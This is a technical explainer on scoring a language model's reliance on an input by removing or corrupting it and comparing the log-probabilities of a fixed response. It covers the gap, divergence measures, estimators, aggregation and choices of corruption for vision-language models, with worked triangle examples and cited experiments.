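# Measuring How Much a Language Model Relies on an Input by Removing It and Comparing Likelihoods

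## What the score is and what relying on an input can mean

A language model often receives other input along with a question, such as a photograph, a retrieved document, the earlier part of a long conversation, or reasoning it has just written. The answer alone rarely shows whether the model used that input, because a model can produce a fluent and even correct answer without using it. A common test is to remove the input and compare likelihoods. The model scores the same response twice, once with the input intact (the full run) and once with it deleted or corrupted (the ablated run), and the researcher measures how far the response's probability drops. If the probability barely changes, the input seems to have contributed little.

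The test is simple to run because it needs only the model's output probabilities, with no human labels, second model or access to the network's internals. The score is easy to overinterpret, mostly because "the model relied on the image" can mean several different things, and the score directly measures only one of them.

### Token probabilities and fixed responses

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all",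 "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. These products get very small (two hundred tokens at one half each come to about 10⁻⁶⁰), so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token the model is certain of has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat between two log-probabilities means one probability is about 2.72 times the other.

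A model can score text that it did not just write. Jurafsky and Martin describe how this works in training, where it is called teacher forcing. At every position, the model receives the true earlier tokens, regardless of what it would have predicted, and the software records the probability that the model assigns to the true next token. The same procedure can score any text. A fixed response is one that was written once and that the model then only scores, such as the model's own earlier output or a reference answer from a dataset.

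The two runs are comparable because they score the same fixed response. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the answers would soon diverge, partly because generation usually involves random sampling, and there would be no matching tokens to compare. With a fixed response, both runs condition on the same earlier response tokens, so any difference in probability comes from the input.

This scheme also covers images, because a vision-language model turns them into tokens too. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector. The language model can then use these visual tokens when it predicts the next word. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* divides a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 1,024 patches, and Anthropic, which counts one token for every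 28-pixel square, counts 1,369 tokens for the same picture. So an image may take up fifty times as much of the prompt as the question about it and still have almost no effect on the answer.

In LLaVA, an open model that much of this research uses, the visual tokens come before the text. Shin (2026) points out in *BTS* that one can therefore delete them and run the same network on what remains, because the language model inside is complete without them. Its predictions then estimate the language prior, which is what the model expects from the remaining text and its trained knowledge alone. In Shin's example, a caption has so far mentioned a plate with a knife, and "fork" is a likely next word whether or not the photograph contains one.

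### The log-probability gap

The log-probability gap of a token is its log-probability in the full run minus its log-probability in the ablated run. Write *y* for the response, *x* for the question, *c* for the input under test and *c̃* for its corruption, meaning whatever stands in for the input in the ablated run. The gap at position *t* is then

$$g_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, \tilde{c}, y_{<t})$$

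Suppose a question asks for the longest side of a right triangle, and only the diagram gives the two shorter sides, 15 and 20. The fixed response begins with "Since" and ends with "25". These are invented but plausible numbers for the two tokens:

| Token | Probability with diagram | Probability without | Log-probability with | Log-probability without | Gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Since" | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.511 | −0.693 | 0.182 |
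| "25" | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.105 | −1.204 | 1.099 |

The diagram made "25" three times as likely, a gap of about 1.10 nats, the natural logarithm of 3. It made "Since" only 1.2 times as likely, because many geometry answers start with that word anyway. Without the diagram, "25" still has a probability of 0.30 because of the language prior, since textbook exercises favour a small number of tidy lengths. Gaps add across tokens as log-probabilities do, so these two tokens together contribute 1.28 nats, a factor of 3.6. Whether to sum the gaps, average them or use another formula is a separate choice.

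Real data show the same contrast between content words and filler. In *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, Lee and Hwang (2026) computed gaps on the picture-and-answer data used to train LLaVA-1.5, blurring the image for the ablated run. The word "white" had a gap of 3.59 nats, which means it was about 36 times as likely with the original picture as with the blurred one. The gaps for "a" and "of" were only 0.03 and 0.01 nats.

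A gap can also be negative, which means that the input made the token less likely. Shin distinguishes this from a gap near zero, which means that the image barely changed the token's probability. If a token has a negative gap but still ranks first, the image lowered its probability, but not enough to change its rank.

The gap covers only the token that the response contains. Research on images often compares the two whole distributions instead, using the KL divergence, which is the gap averaged over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the full run's probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Multimodal researchers call the result visual dependency, and *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) interprets it as the information that the image supplies about the next token. *PEAR* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where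 the model writes several responses to each question, usually with a chain of thought (the reasoning before the answer), and a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of, say, 1 or 0. A number called the advantage then determines how strongly training makes a response, or one token in it, more or less likely. A simple version subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, so if two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

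### Where the method comes from

Methods that explain a model's prediction by removing part of its input predate large language models. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 of them and traced their reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if two cases are alike in all but one circumstance and turn out differently, that circumstance contributed to the difference. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they track, and how they summarise the result. Here the behaviour is the log-probability of a fixed response. We still have to choose how to remove the input, and that choice can change the score a good deal.

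Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used an early version of this method for language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, erased one word at a time, and measured how the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. The score from removing one piece of the context and keeping the rest is now usually called a leave-one-out score. Some of their scores were negative, meaning that the correct label became more likely when the word was erased. This happened with "bonehead" in a review praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

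In the same paper, several classifiers built on one popular set of word vectors relied heavily on a single dimension out of fifty. When the researchers deleted that dimension and retrained, another took its place. When they deleted both and retrained again, accuracy did not drop. A high score therefore describes how much the trained model relies on an input, but does not show that the task requires it.

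A second line of work measured how much earlier text language models use. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) gave LSTMs, the recurrent networks that came before today's transformers, only the most recent *n* tokens of a text. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) got about 1% worse when the context shrank to 150 tokens on one dataset and 250 on the other, so they estimated the usable context at about 200 tokens. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made almost no difference, but replacing them with random text did, so the model was using which words appeared there and not their order. The 200-token estimate is outdated, but their caveat about the method still holds. The model had never trained on contexts altered in these ways, so some of the extra loss may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

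Fernandes, Yin and colleagues used the log-probability gap in its present form, with one model run with and without context, in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021). They wanted to know whether translation systems use the preceding sentences they receive. Earlier comparisons could involve two different models, so a difference in training or even in random seed could be mistaken for an effect of context. Using one model for both runs removes that problem. Their measure averages over a whole test set, and *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extended it to single sentences and words.

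Contrastive decoding uses the same kind of subtraction to change what a model writes. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) favoured tokens that a large model rates much higher than a small one does. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) contrasted a single model with and without its context, which made summaries more faithful to the source and helped the context override what the model had learned in training.

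### Three claims in one phrase

Fernandes and colleagues remark that nobody has a clear definition of "context usage", and settle the matter by stipulation: in their paper the phrase means the information gain and nothing else. Most readers will hear more in it than that. "The model relies on the input" can make at least three claims:

- The input made this output more likely.
- Changing the input would change the output.
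- The output rests on the relevant content of the input.

The gap directly measures whether the input made the output more likely. The other two claims need further evidence.

The size of the gap does not determine whether the model's answer changes. In the triangle example, removing the diagram lowers the probability of "25" from 0.90 to 0.30, a gap of more than one nat. If 0.45 of the remaining 0.70 goes to "20", a model that always picks the most likely token will switch to "20". If the 0.70 is spread over dozens of numbers, "25" is still the most likely token and the answer stays the same. A small gap can also change the answer. If removing the image on a yes-or-no question lowers "yes" from 0.52 to 0.48, the answer changes to "no", although the gap is only 0.08 nats, less than half the gap for "Since".

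(A model that samples at random blurs this distinction for one-token answers, since it would write "25" in 90% of attempts with the diagram and 30% without. For longer responses the distinction returns, because a change in an early token can send everything after it in another direction.)

The direct way to find out whether removing an input changes the output is to have the model answer again without it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this with hints in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*: they delete a line such as "Hint: B" from a question and record whether the answer changes, and to what. Fernandes and colleagues checked how well the gap tracks changes of this sort. They used test sets in which the model must choose between a correct and an incorrect translation, for example whether English "it" should become *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, which depends on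 an earlier sentence. They correlated each example's gap with whether the model chose correctly only when it had the context. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These correlations are positive but low, so a large gap on one example is weak evidence that the context decided the choice.

It is harder still to tell whether the output relies on the relevant content. Lee and Hwang kept one question and answer fixed and changed only the picture. The answer said that a white cat is sitting on the floor next to its bowl. The average gap was 0.923 nats per token with a matching photograph and −0.520 with a photograph of a dog, as one would hope. But with a cat that was not white, the gap was still 0.409. The answer was wrong about that picture, but the score was well above zero because the picture supported enough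 of the sentence to outweigh the word it contradicted.

An input can help even when its content doesn't matter. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier research that attributed most of the benefit of extra context in translation to uninterpretable effects, such as the added text acting as noise that stabilized training.

The gap carries some information about correctness. Shin asked LLaVA-1.5-7B yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, and treated a low gap on the answer token as a sign that the answer might be wrong. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the lower gap 78 to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap can therefore help in deciding which answers to check, but it doesn't show that the model got any particular answer from the right part of the picture.

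That requires changing the content and checking whether the answer changes to match. A model that works from the labels should answer 15 if the triangle is redrawn with sides of 9 and 12. It should still answer 25 if only the triangle's colour changes.

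## Computing the score from two passes of the model

Computing the log-probability gap takes five steps. Most of the alternatives in the literature change only the fourth.

1. Take a fixed response, either the model's own or a reference answer.
2. In the full run, record the log-probability of each response token.
3. In the ablated run, record the log-probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. At each position, subtract the ablated log-probability from the full one, or compare the two runs by another formula.
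5. To get one number for the whole response, combine the token scores.

Both passes are quick because they only score existing text, so the model can process all positions at once instead of writing one token at a time. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, scored every response that a model wrote during training. The extra pass lengthened training by about 10%, from 15.5 to 17.0 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 91.2 to 100.3 hours for one with 32 billion.

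The tokens being scored need to have the same positions in both runs. Deleting an image that takes up a thousand tokens moves every later token a thousand positions earlier, and because the model encodes positions, some of the change in probability may come from the move. *Not All Tokens See Equally* avoids this by leaving the visual tokens in place and blocking the text's attention to them.

### Formulas for comparing the runs

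Let *P* be the full run's distribution over the next token at some position, *Q* the ablated run's, and *y* the response's actual token there. In the triangle example, suppose the full run gives "25" a probability of 0.90 and "20" a probability of 0.05, while the ablated run gives them 0.30 and 0.45. The remaining 0.05 and 0.25 go to other tokens, which the calculation below treats as one token for brevity.

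| Measure | Formula | Score at "25" | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability gap | $\log P(y) - \log Q(y)$ | 1.10 | any number |
| Probability difference | $P(y) - Q(y)$ | 0.60 | −1 to 1 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$ | 0.80 | 0 upwards |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q, M)$, with $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ | 0.21 | 0 to 0.69 |
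| Hellinger distance | $\sqrt{1 - \sum_v \sqrt{P(v)\,Q(v)}}$ | 0.47 | 0 to 1 |

Like the gap, the probability difference uses only the token in the response. The other three measures use the whole vocabulary, so they can detect a change that leaves that token's probability the same. Suppose the token in the response has a probability of 0.30 in both runs, while the image raises a second token from 0.05 to 0.65 and lowers a third from 0.65 to 0.05. The gap is zero and the KL divergence is 1.54 nats. Whether this counts as reliance depends on what one wants to measure, since the image changed what the model was likely to write without making the token in the response more likely.

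KL divergence weights each token by its probability in the full run, so it is not symmetric, and a token that only the ablated run favours adds little to it. Swapping the two runs in the triangle example raises the score from 0.80 to 1.06. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each run with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric and keeps it below the natural logarithm of 2. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to weight each token's uncertainty when computing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Hellinger distance is also symmetric and bounded, but it uses square roots instead of logarithms.

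Logarithms magnify changes in the probability of unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the full run and 0.00001 in the ablated run has a gap of 4.6 nats, four times the gap for "25", even though its probability changed by less than 0.001. If the token is a surname that appears only in a retrieved document, the researcher wants to detect that hundredfold rise, and the probability difference would miss it. If it's an odd turn of phrase, the 4.6 nats are mostly a nuisance. Reference answers written by people probably contain more unlikely tokens than the model's own output does, because they weren't sampled from the model's distribution.

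The full KL divergence avoids this problem because it multiplies the 4.6 nats by the token's probability of 0.001, so the token adds less than 0.005 nats to the total.

The difference in entropy between the two runs is a poor score because it can be zero even when the input changes the model's answer. (Entropy is the average of −log *p* over the distribution, and it is high when the probability is spread out.) Subtracting the entropy of the full run from that of the ablated run measures only how much the input reduces the model's uncertainty. *Not All Tokens See Equally* gives the example of a picture of a blue orange and a question about its colour. Suppose a model puts 0.95 on "orange" and 0.05 on "blue" without the picture, and the reverse with it. The entropy is the same in both runs, so the difference is zero, while the KL divergence is 2.65 nats.

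### Estimating the divergence from one token

Exact KL divergence needs the probability of every vocabulary token at every position in both runs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 2,048 tokens, that is about 205 million numbers per run. This seems feasible for a one-off measurement, because the software can process a few positions at a time and keep only the result, although *Not All Tokens See Equally* describes it as practically prohibitive for large models. It is a real burden in training, where the calculation repeats for many responses at every step, and several methods in this area use an estimate that needs only the probabilities of the token written at each position.

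The log-probability gap is already such an estimate. If the model drew the token from *P*, the average gap over all the tokens it might have drawn is, by definition, the KL divergence. But individual gaps vary a lot, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that such estimates can be negative, although a true KL divergence cannot. The paper's remedy is Rao-Blackwellization, a standard technique that replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average wherever that average can be computed. For a single token position, the exact average is the full-vocabulary KL.

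A cheaper remedy comes from a blog post by the AI researcher John Schulman. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed an estimate that uses half the squared log-ratio, which is biased but varies less, and then showed how to remove the bias. The version now in wide use is

$$k = r - 1 - \log r, \qquad r = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

where *r* is the ablated probability divided by the full one. The term −log *r* is just the gap. The average of *r* over tokens drawn from *P* is 1, because multiplying each ratio by *P* leaves *Q*, and *Q* adds up to one. So adding *r* − 1 to the gap leaves the average unchanged. It also keeps every single value at zero or above, since log *r* is never larger than *r* − 1.

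In the triangle example, the estimate is 0.43 if the model writes "25", 5.80 if it writes "20" and 2.39 if it writes anything else. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, these average to 0.80, the exact KL divergence. But nine times out of ten the researcher gets 0.43, about half the true value, and the rare larger scores raise the average. The estimate therefore matches the KL divergence only when averaged over many sampled tokens. Methods that rank individual tokens by it, like those in *Not All Tokens See Equally* and *PEAR*, don't benefit from that averaging.

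People often call this the low-variance estimator, which is accurate when the two distributions are close. "Since" has a probability of 0.60 with the diagram and 0.50 without it. If we treat all other tokens as one, the standard deviation of the estimate there is about 0.005 nats, against 0.20 for the plain gap. At "25", however, the standard deviation is 1.22 nats for the estimator and 0.91 for the gap. The estimator therefore works worst at positions where the input matters a lot, which are the ones researchers most want to find.

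The estimate also loses the sign of the change. A token whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when the image is removed scores 0.43, while one whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90 scores 0.90, so the token that the image made *less* likely gets about twice the score. The asymmetry grows with the size of the change. When the log-probability with the image minus that without it is +3 nats, the estimate is about 2, but at −3 nats it is about 16. This is harmless in an average, where it helps make the total correct, but it misleads anyone who reads a high score as evidence that the image supported the word.

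According to the PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the scored tokens are sampled from the distribution that the calculation treats as their source. On other tokens the result is still non-negative, but it no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. This rules out reference answers, text by another model, and greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token. A greedy model would write "25" and score 0.43 every time, so averaging more responses would not change the result. *Not All Tokens See Equally* used greedy decoding to analyze which kinds of words depend on the image. If its scores came from the single-token formula, they are not estimates of KL divergence, although the finding that numbers and geometric terms score higher than filler may still hold.

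### Which way up the ratio goes

The formula works only if the two probabilities are divided in the right order, and papers differ on that order. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAPO, a method that trains a model to increase a score of this kind. The paper writes the ratio as the full probability over the ablated one and puts it into the same formula. *PEAR* cites PAPO as its source but writes the ratio as the ablated probability over the full one.

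With the ratio as PAPO prints it, the average over sampled tokens is

$$\sum_v \frac{P(v)^2}{Q(v)} - 1 - \mathrm{KL}(P, Q)$$

The first two terms make up the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, in which squared differences count for more where *Q* is small. So the printed version estimates chi-squared minus KL. In the triangle example that is 1.72 − 0.80 = 0.92, not far from the KL divergence of 0.80. For individual tokens the two versions can differ enormously:

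| Probability with image | Probability without | Gap | Probability difference | Estimate, ablated over full | Estimate, full over ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.10 | −0.60 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.61 | 0.001 | 3.62 | 94.39 |

If PAPO's training software used the printed ratio, a single rare token could outweigh a hundred tokens like "25".

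There are reasons to suspect a misprint. Wang and colleagues write the ratio for the whole response rather than for each token. For a response of 200 tokens with an average gap of 0.09 nats, that ratio would be about 66 million, so the software almost certainly worked token by token. They also print the entropy of a response as its log-probability, without the minus sign that entropy needs. *PEAR* cites the same paper for its own entropy estimate and includes the minus sign. However, the appendix to PAPO repeats the ratio exactly as it appears in the main text. Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should first check the training code, because the paper alone doesn't show which version the software computed.

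### A comparison of three measures

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the choice of measure matters. Their method, VPPO, uses the score to determine which responses and tokens count most in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, three times, changing only the measure. They then averaged each version's accuracy over eight visual reasoning benchmarks.

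| Measure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 57.5% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 56.9% |
| Drop in the written token's probability | 50.3% |

The same training without any visual score reached 55.0%, so the probability difference was worse than no score. It also fell behind KL on all eight benchmarks. The gap between KL and Jensen-Shannon is too small to conclude much from. Jensen-Shannon beat KL on one benchmark, and in another of the paper's experiments, sampling five responses per question instead of eight changed the average by a full point.

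Huang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the probability difference covering only the generated token, while the two divergences cover the whole distribution, but their implementation appendix makes this doubtful. It says that they computed KL with "low_var_kl", a function from the public training framework EasyR1, and used the same memory-saving technique for Jensen-Shannon. *Not All Tokens See Equally* also builds on EasyR1 and describes its own low-variance estimate as using only the generated token. If "low_var_kl" is that estimate, then all three measures were computed from the same two probabilities, and none could detect changes in how the model distributed probability among the other tokens.

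The difference would then have to come from how the formulas order tokens. Among the three tokens in the earlier table, the probability difference ranks the one with probabilities 0.90 and 0.30 first, and the single-token estimate ranks it last. VPPO updates the model only on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores, so the order determines which tokens the model learns from. The probability difference also ranks every token that the image made less likely at the bottom, while the single-token estimate may rank such tokens near the top. Those tokens may be useful to train on, or the rare ones may be, and the experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. It also tests each measure as a guide for training, and a measure could do well at that without being the most accurate account of what the model relied on.

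### Is the score an amount of information?

*Not All Tokens See Equally* uses a derivation from conditional mutual information to support interpreting the KL score as information. Conditional mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing (here the image) reduces uncertainty about another (the next token), given what one already knows (the question and the response so far). The appendix shows that this quantity equals the average KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the image. It then drops the average and concludes that the score for one image is the exact number of bits the image contributed.

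The equality holds only if "the prediction without it" is the model's prediction averaged over all the images that could have accompanied the text, weighted by how likely each image was. The derivation assumes this when it describes the text-only prediction as "visually-marginalized". An actual ablated run gives the network's output when the image is blank, masked or missing, which isn't guaranteed to match that average.

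The size of the error has a simple form. Write *P<sub>c</sub>* for the prediction with image *c*, *P̄* for the average of these predictions over possible images, *Q* for the ablated run, and *I* for the mutual information. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_c, Q)\big] = I + \mathrm{KL}(\bar P, Q)$$

The second term on the right is never negative, so the average score can overstate the information but never understate it.

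For example, suppose that a question is equally likely to come with either of two triangles, one that makes the answer 25 and one that makes it 15. With either triangle, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.10. The average prediction is then 0.50 for each answer, and the mutual information is 0.37 nats. Suppose also that the model, given a blank image, puts 0.80 on "25" because that answer is more common in textbooks. The KL score is 0.04 nats for the first triangle and 1.15 for the second, with an average of 0.59. This average exceeds the mutual information by 0.22 nats because the blank-image prediction differs from the average prediction. The score for a single picture can be off in either direction, since 0.04 is far below 0.37 and 1.15 is far above it.

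The problem is clearer with a model that cannot tell the triangles apart. Suppose it gives each number a probability of 0.50 whichever diagram it receives, and still puts 0.80 on "25" for a blank image. The model now gets no information about the answer from the diagram, but the score is still 0.22 nats because the model responds to the presence of a diagram, whatever it shows.

A researcher could get closer to the true quantity by running the model with many alternative images and averaging the resulting probabilities. This takes one pass per image and requires deciding which images count as possible. Often training the model on the same kinds of questions with the image missing could also help. The prediction that minimises loss in those cases is the average over images, so the model's ablated run should come close to it. Without either step, the score is still a valid comparison between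 two runs of the model, but it doesn't count bits from the image.

### From token scores to one score for a response

The sum of the gaps is easy to interpret because it is the log-probability gap of the whole response, but it grows with length. Suppose a model answers the triangle question with the single token "25", which has a gap of 1.10 nats. If it first writes 199 tokens of explanation, each with a gap of 0.01 nats, the sum rises to 3.09 nats, and nearly two thirds of that comes from tokens that the diagram hardly affected.

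Averaging, by contrast, makes long responses look less dependent on the input, because they contain more words that would appear in any response. The mean is 1.10 nats per token for the one-token answer and 0.015 for the long one, although the diagram mattered equally to the number given in each answer. This is a serious problem in practice because the scores are very uneven. When Huang and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's solutions to geometry and other mathematics problems that need the diagram, the number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as the score rose. The mean per response was typically around 0.09, which represents neither the many tokens near zero nor the few that account for most of the total.

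Taking the maximum avoids dilution, but it makes the result depend on a single token, which may well be rare and have an inflated score. Longer responses have more chances to contain such a token. *PEAR* and *Not All Tokens See Equally* first compress the scores by replacing each score *s* with log(1 + *s*), which would reduce a score of 94.39 to 4.56 and keep the tokens in the same order.

Other methods compare tokens only within a response. Hoche and colleagues divide each token's score by the response's total, so the results always add up to one. This suits their purpose of weighting the tokens within one answer, but it removes information about how much the answer as a whole depended on the image. Scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, for example, give the same shares as scores of 1, 1 and 2.

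Selecting a fixed share of the top tokens has the same drawback, and it may explain a disagreement between two of these papers. Huang and colleagues highlighted the top 40% of tokens in a geometry solution and found "Since" and "Therefore" among them, which they took as a sign that the logical structure of the proof depends on the image. *PEAR* also looks at a geometry problem, but uses the same kind of words as examples of tokens that depend only weakly on the image. Both observations can be correct, because when a few tokens hold most of the score, the 40% cut-off falls close to zero and a word with almost no score can make the list.

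## Choosing what to put in place of the removed input

A log-probability gap compares the input with whatever replaces it in the ablated run, so different replacements can give very different scores. In the example with two triangles, the model gives "25" a probability of 0.90 when it has the right diagram. With a blank image, the probability is 0.80, a gap of 0.12 nats. With the other triangle's diagram, it is 0.10, a gap of 2.20 nats. Averaging the predictions for the two diagrams gives a probability of 0.50 and a gap of 0.59 nats.

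These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. Using the blank image tests how much the diagram adds to what the model would guess from an empty picture, while using the other diagram tests how much it matters which triangle the model received. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) makes the same point about all explanations of this type, that part of an input is "important" only compared with a replacement the researcher chose. Researchers therefore have to report the replacement along with the score.

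### What each corruption removes and leaves behind

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement doesn't depend on the original input, and partial if it does. Deleting the image or replacing it with a blank image or another item's image is total. Masking patches, blurring, adding noise and occluding part of the image are partial, because they preserve some information from the original. The distinction matters most for low scores. If a partial ablation barely changes the probability, the model may not rely on the image, or it may rely on the information that was preserved.

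| Corruption | What survives | What else changes | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The prompt gets shorter, later tokens move, and the question may refer to something missing | Is the response more likely than with the remaining text alone? |
| Blank or grey image | At most the picture's size | The model receives a picture with nothing in it | Is it more likely than with an empty picture? |
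| Masked patches | A random share of the picture | Black squares with sharp edges appear | Does it need more than the visible patches? |
| Blur | Layout, colours and large shapes | The picture looks out of focus | Does it need fine detail, such as small print? |
| Noise | Large shapes | Every patch gains a texture it did not have | How well does it withstand a degraded picture? |
| Another item's image | Only what the two items share | The new picture may contradict the response | Does it matter that the model received this image? |
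| Random document | Only a shared format or topic | Irrelevant text may distract or mislead | Does it matter that the model received this document? |
| Local occlusion | Everything outside the chosen region | The picture has a hole in it | Does it need this region? |

Deleting the input can leave a prompt that makes no sense. If a question refers to "the triangle in the diagram" but the diagram is gone, the model may well begin its answer with "I can't see a diagram". Suppose that without the diagram, this opening has a probability of 0.80 and "Since" has a probability of 0.10, and that with the diagram, "Since" has a probability of 0.60. The gap at "Since" is then 1.79 nats, which is more than the 1.10 nats at "25" in the first triangle example, although "Since" carries no information about the triangle. A blank image can cause the same problem.

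Blank images also vary. Huang and colleagues tested a solid grey one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a black one in *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026). TTIQ, an earlier method they used for comparison, replaces the image with an array of zeros. The result can be equivalent to black or to an average colour, depending on whether the zeros go in before or after the software rescales the pixel values.

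With randomly masked patches, the score depends on which patches are masked. Huang and colleagues divide the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turn each one black with probability one half. If each of the triangle's two side labels fits inside one square, both labels stay visible in a quarter of all draws, and the gap at "25" may then be close to zero. Averaging over several random masks would fix this, but each extra mask requires another pass. The size of the squares also matters, because Qwen2.5-VL, the model in that experiment, merges each block of two by two squares into a single visual token, so on average only one token in sixteen loses all its pixels.

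Adding noise to an image removes less information than it seems to. The noise in the same experiment has a standard deviation of 189 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough to push about half of all pixels to pure black or pure white. But the noise is independent for each pixel, so it mostly cancels out over an area. With the noise added, a black square of 14 by 14 pixels still averages about 68 and a white one about 187, each give or take 6, so a model could easily tell them apart. The strokes of a digit are too thin for the noise to cancel out, so in a geometry diagram it would probably hide the numbers but leave any large filled shapes visible. Wang and colleagues found that noisy pictures typically stay recognisable even at high noise levels, so they masked patches instead.

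Blurring an image keeps large shapes but makes small text unreadable. The effect depends on the image's resolution, since a radius of 6 pixels may erase the labels in a small diagram but leave them readable in a large one.

Swapping in another item's image avoids giving the model an empty picture. The model receives an ordinary diagram with an ordinary question, and all the token positions can stay the same if the two pictures are the same size. However, the new picture brings its own content. In the opening example, the gap of 2.20 nats combines the effects of removing the evidence for 25 and adding evidence for 15. Swapping in a random document has the same drawback. The document may also be obviously off topic, in which case the model may ignore it and behave much as it would with no document.

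*SIVA-RL* (Tang, Ning et al., 2026) introduces a compromise called PatchSwap, which covers some cells of a picture with copies of cells from elsewhere in the same picture. The two cells must be a minimum distance apart, so that a patch isn't replaced by its near-identical neighbour. The result has no black squares and keeps the colours and style of the original. This seems a sensible way to damage local evidence in a photograph. The effect on a diagram is harder to predict, because most copies would be of white background and would erase what they cover, while an occasional copy could put one side's length label next to another side.

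Local occlusion needs a rule for choosing the region. Zhang and colleagues add up the attention from a response's reasoning tokens to each part of the image, and black out the parts with the highest totals. They cover 60% of the image tokens, so the occlusion isn't very local. Each response gets its own mask, so a difference in score between two responses to the same question may come from how much each response relied on the picture or from what each mask hid.

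### Comparisons between corruptions

Most of the evidence about which corruption works best comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers train a model several times with a score of this kind, changing only the corruption, and compare the resulting models' accuracy. Huang and colleagues did this with VPPO. Zhang and colleagues did it with small models that adapt to a benchmark using 20 unlabelled questions, with a reward that combines agreement among the model's answers and a bonus for the score. The figures below are average accuracies in percent over eight benchmarks, except that one of Zhang's eight uses a measure of counting error. The two papers use different benchmarks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

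| Corruption | Huang, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zhang, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Zhang, InternVL3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visual score in training | 55.0 | 64.25 | 58.97 |
| Whole image grey (Huang) or black (Zhang) | 56.4 | 64.38 | 61.45 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.5 | 63.47 | 60.73 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Random patches black | 57.5 | 65.06 | 61.07 |
| Most-attended patches black | not tested | 65.88 | 62.63 |

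In the VPPO experiment, all four corruptions beat training without a visual score, and random patches came first on six of the eight benchmarks. Their largest lead over the grey image was on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, where they scored 46.5% against 43.3%. But their overall lead is about one point, and only one figure is reported per corruption, with no spread across repeated training runs. Each accuracy is an average over eight sampled answers per question, which doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. Changing the number of sampled responses in training also moved the average by a point, so this is weak evidence that random patches are better.

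Random patches may work well because different corruptions rank the tokens differently, which changes the 40% of tokens that the model learns from. This is more likely than Huang and colleagues' suggestion that the patches force the model to reason from incomplete visual evidence. That doesn't fit their method, because the model writes its responses with the full picture and the masked picture is used only to score them.

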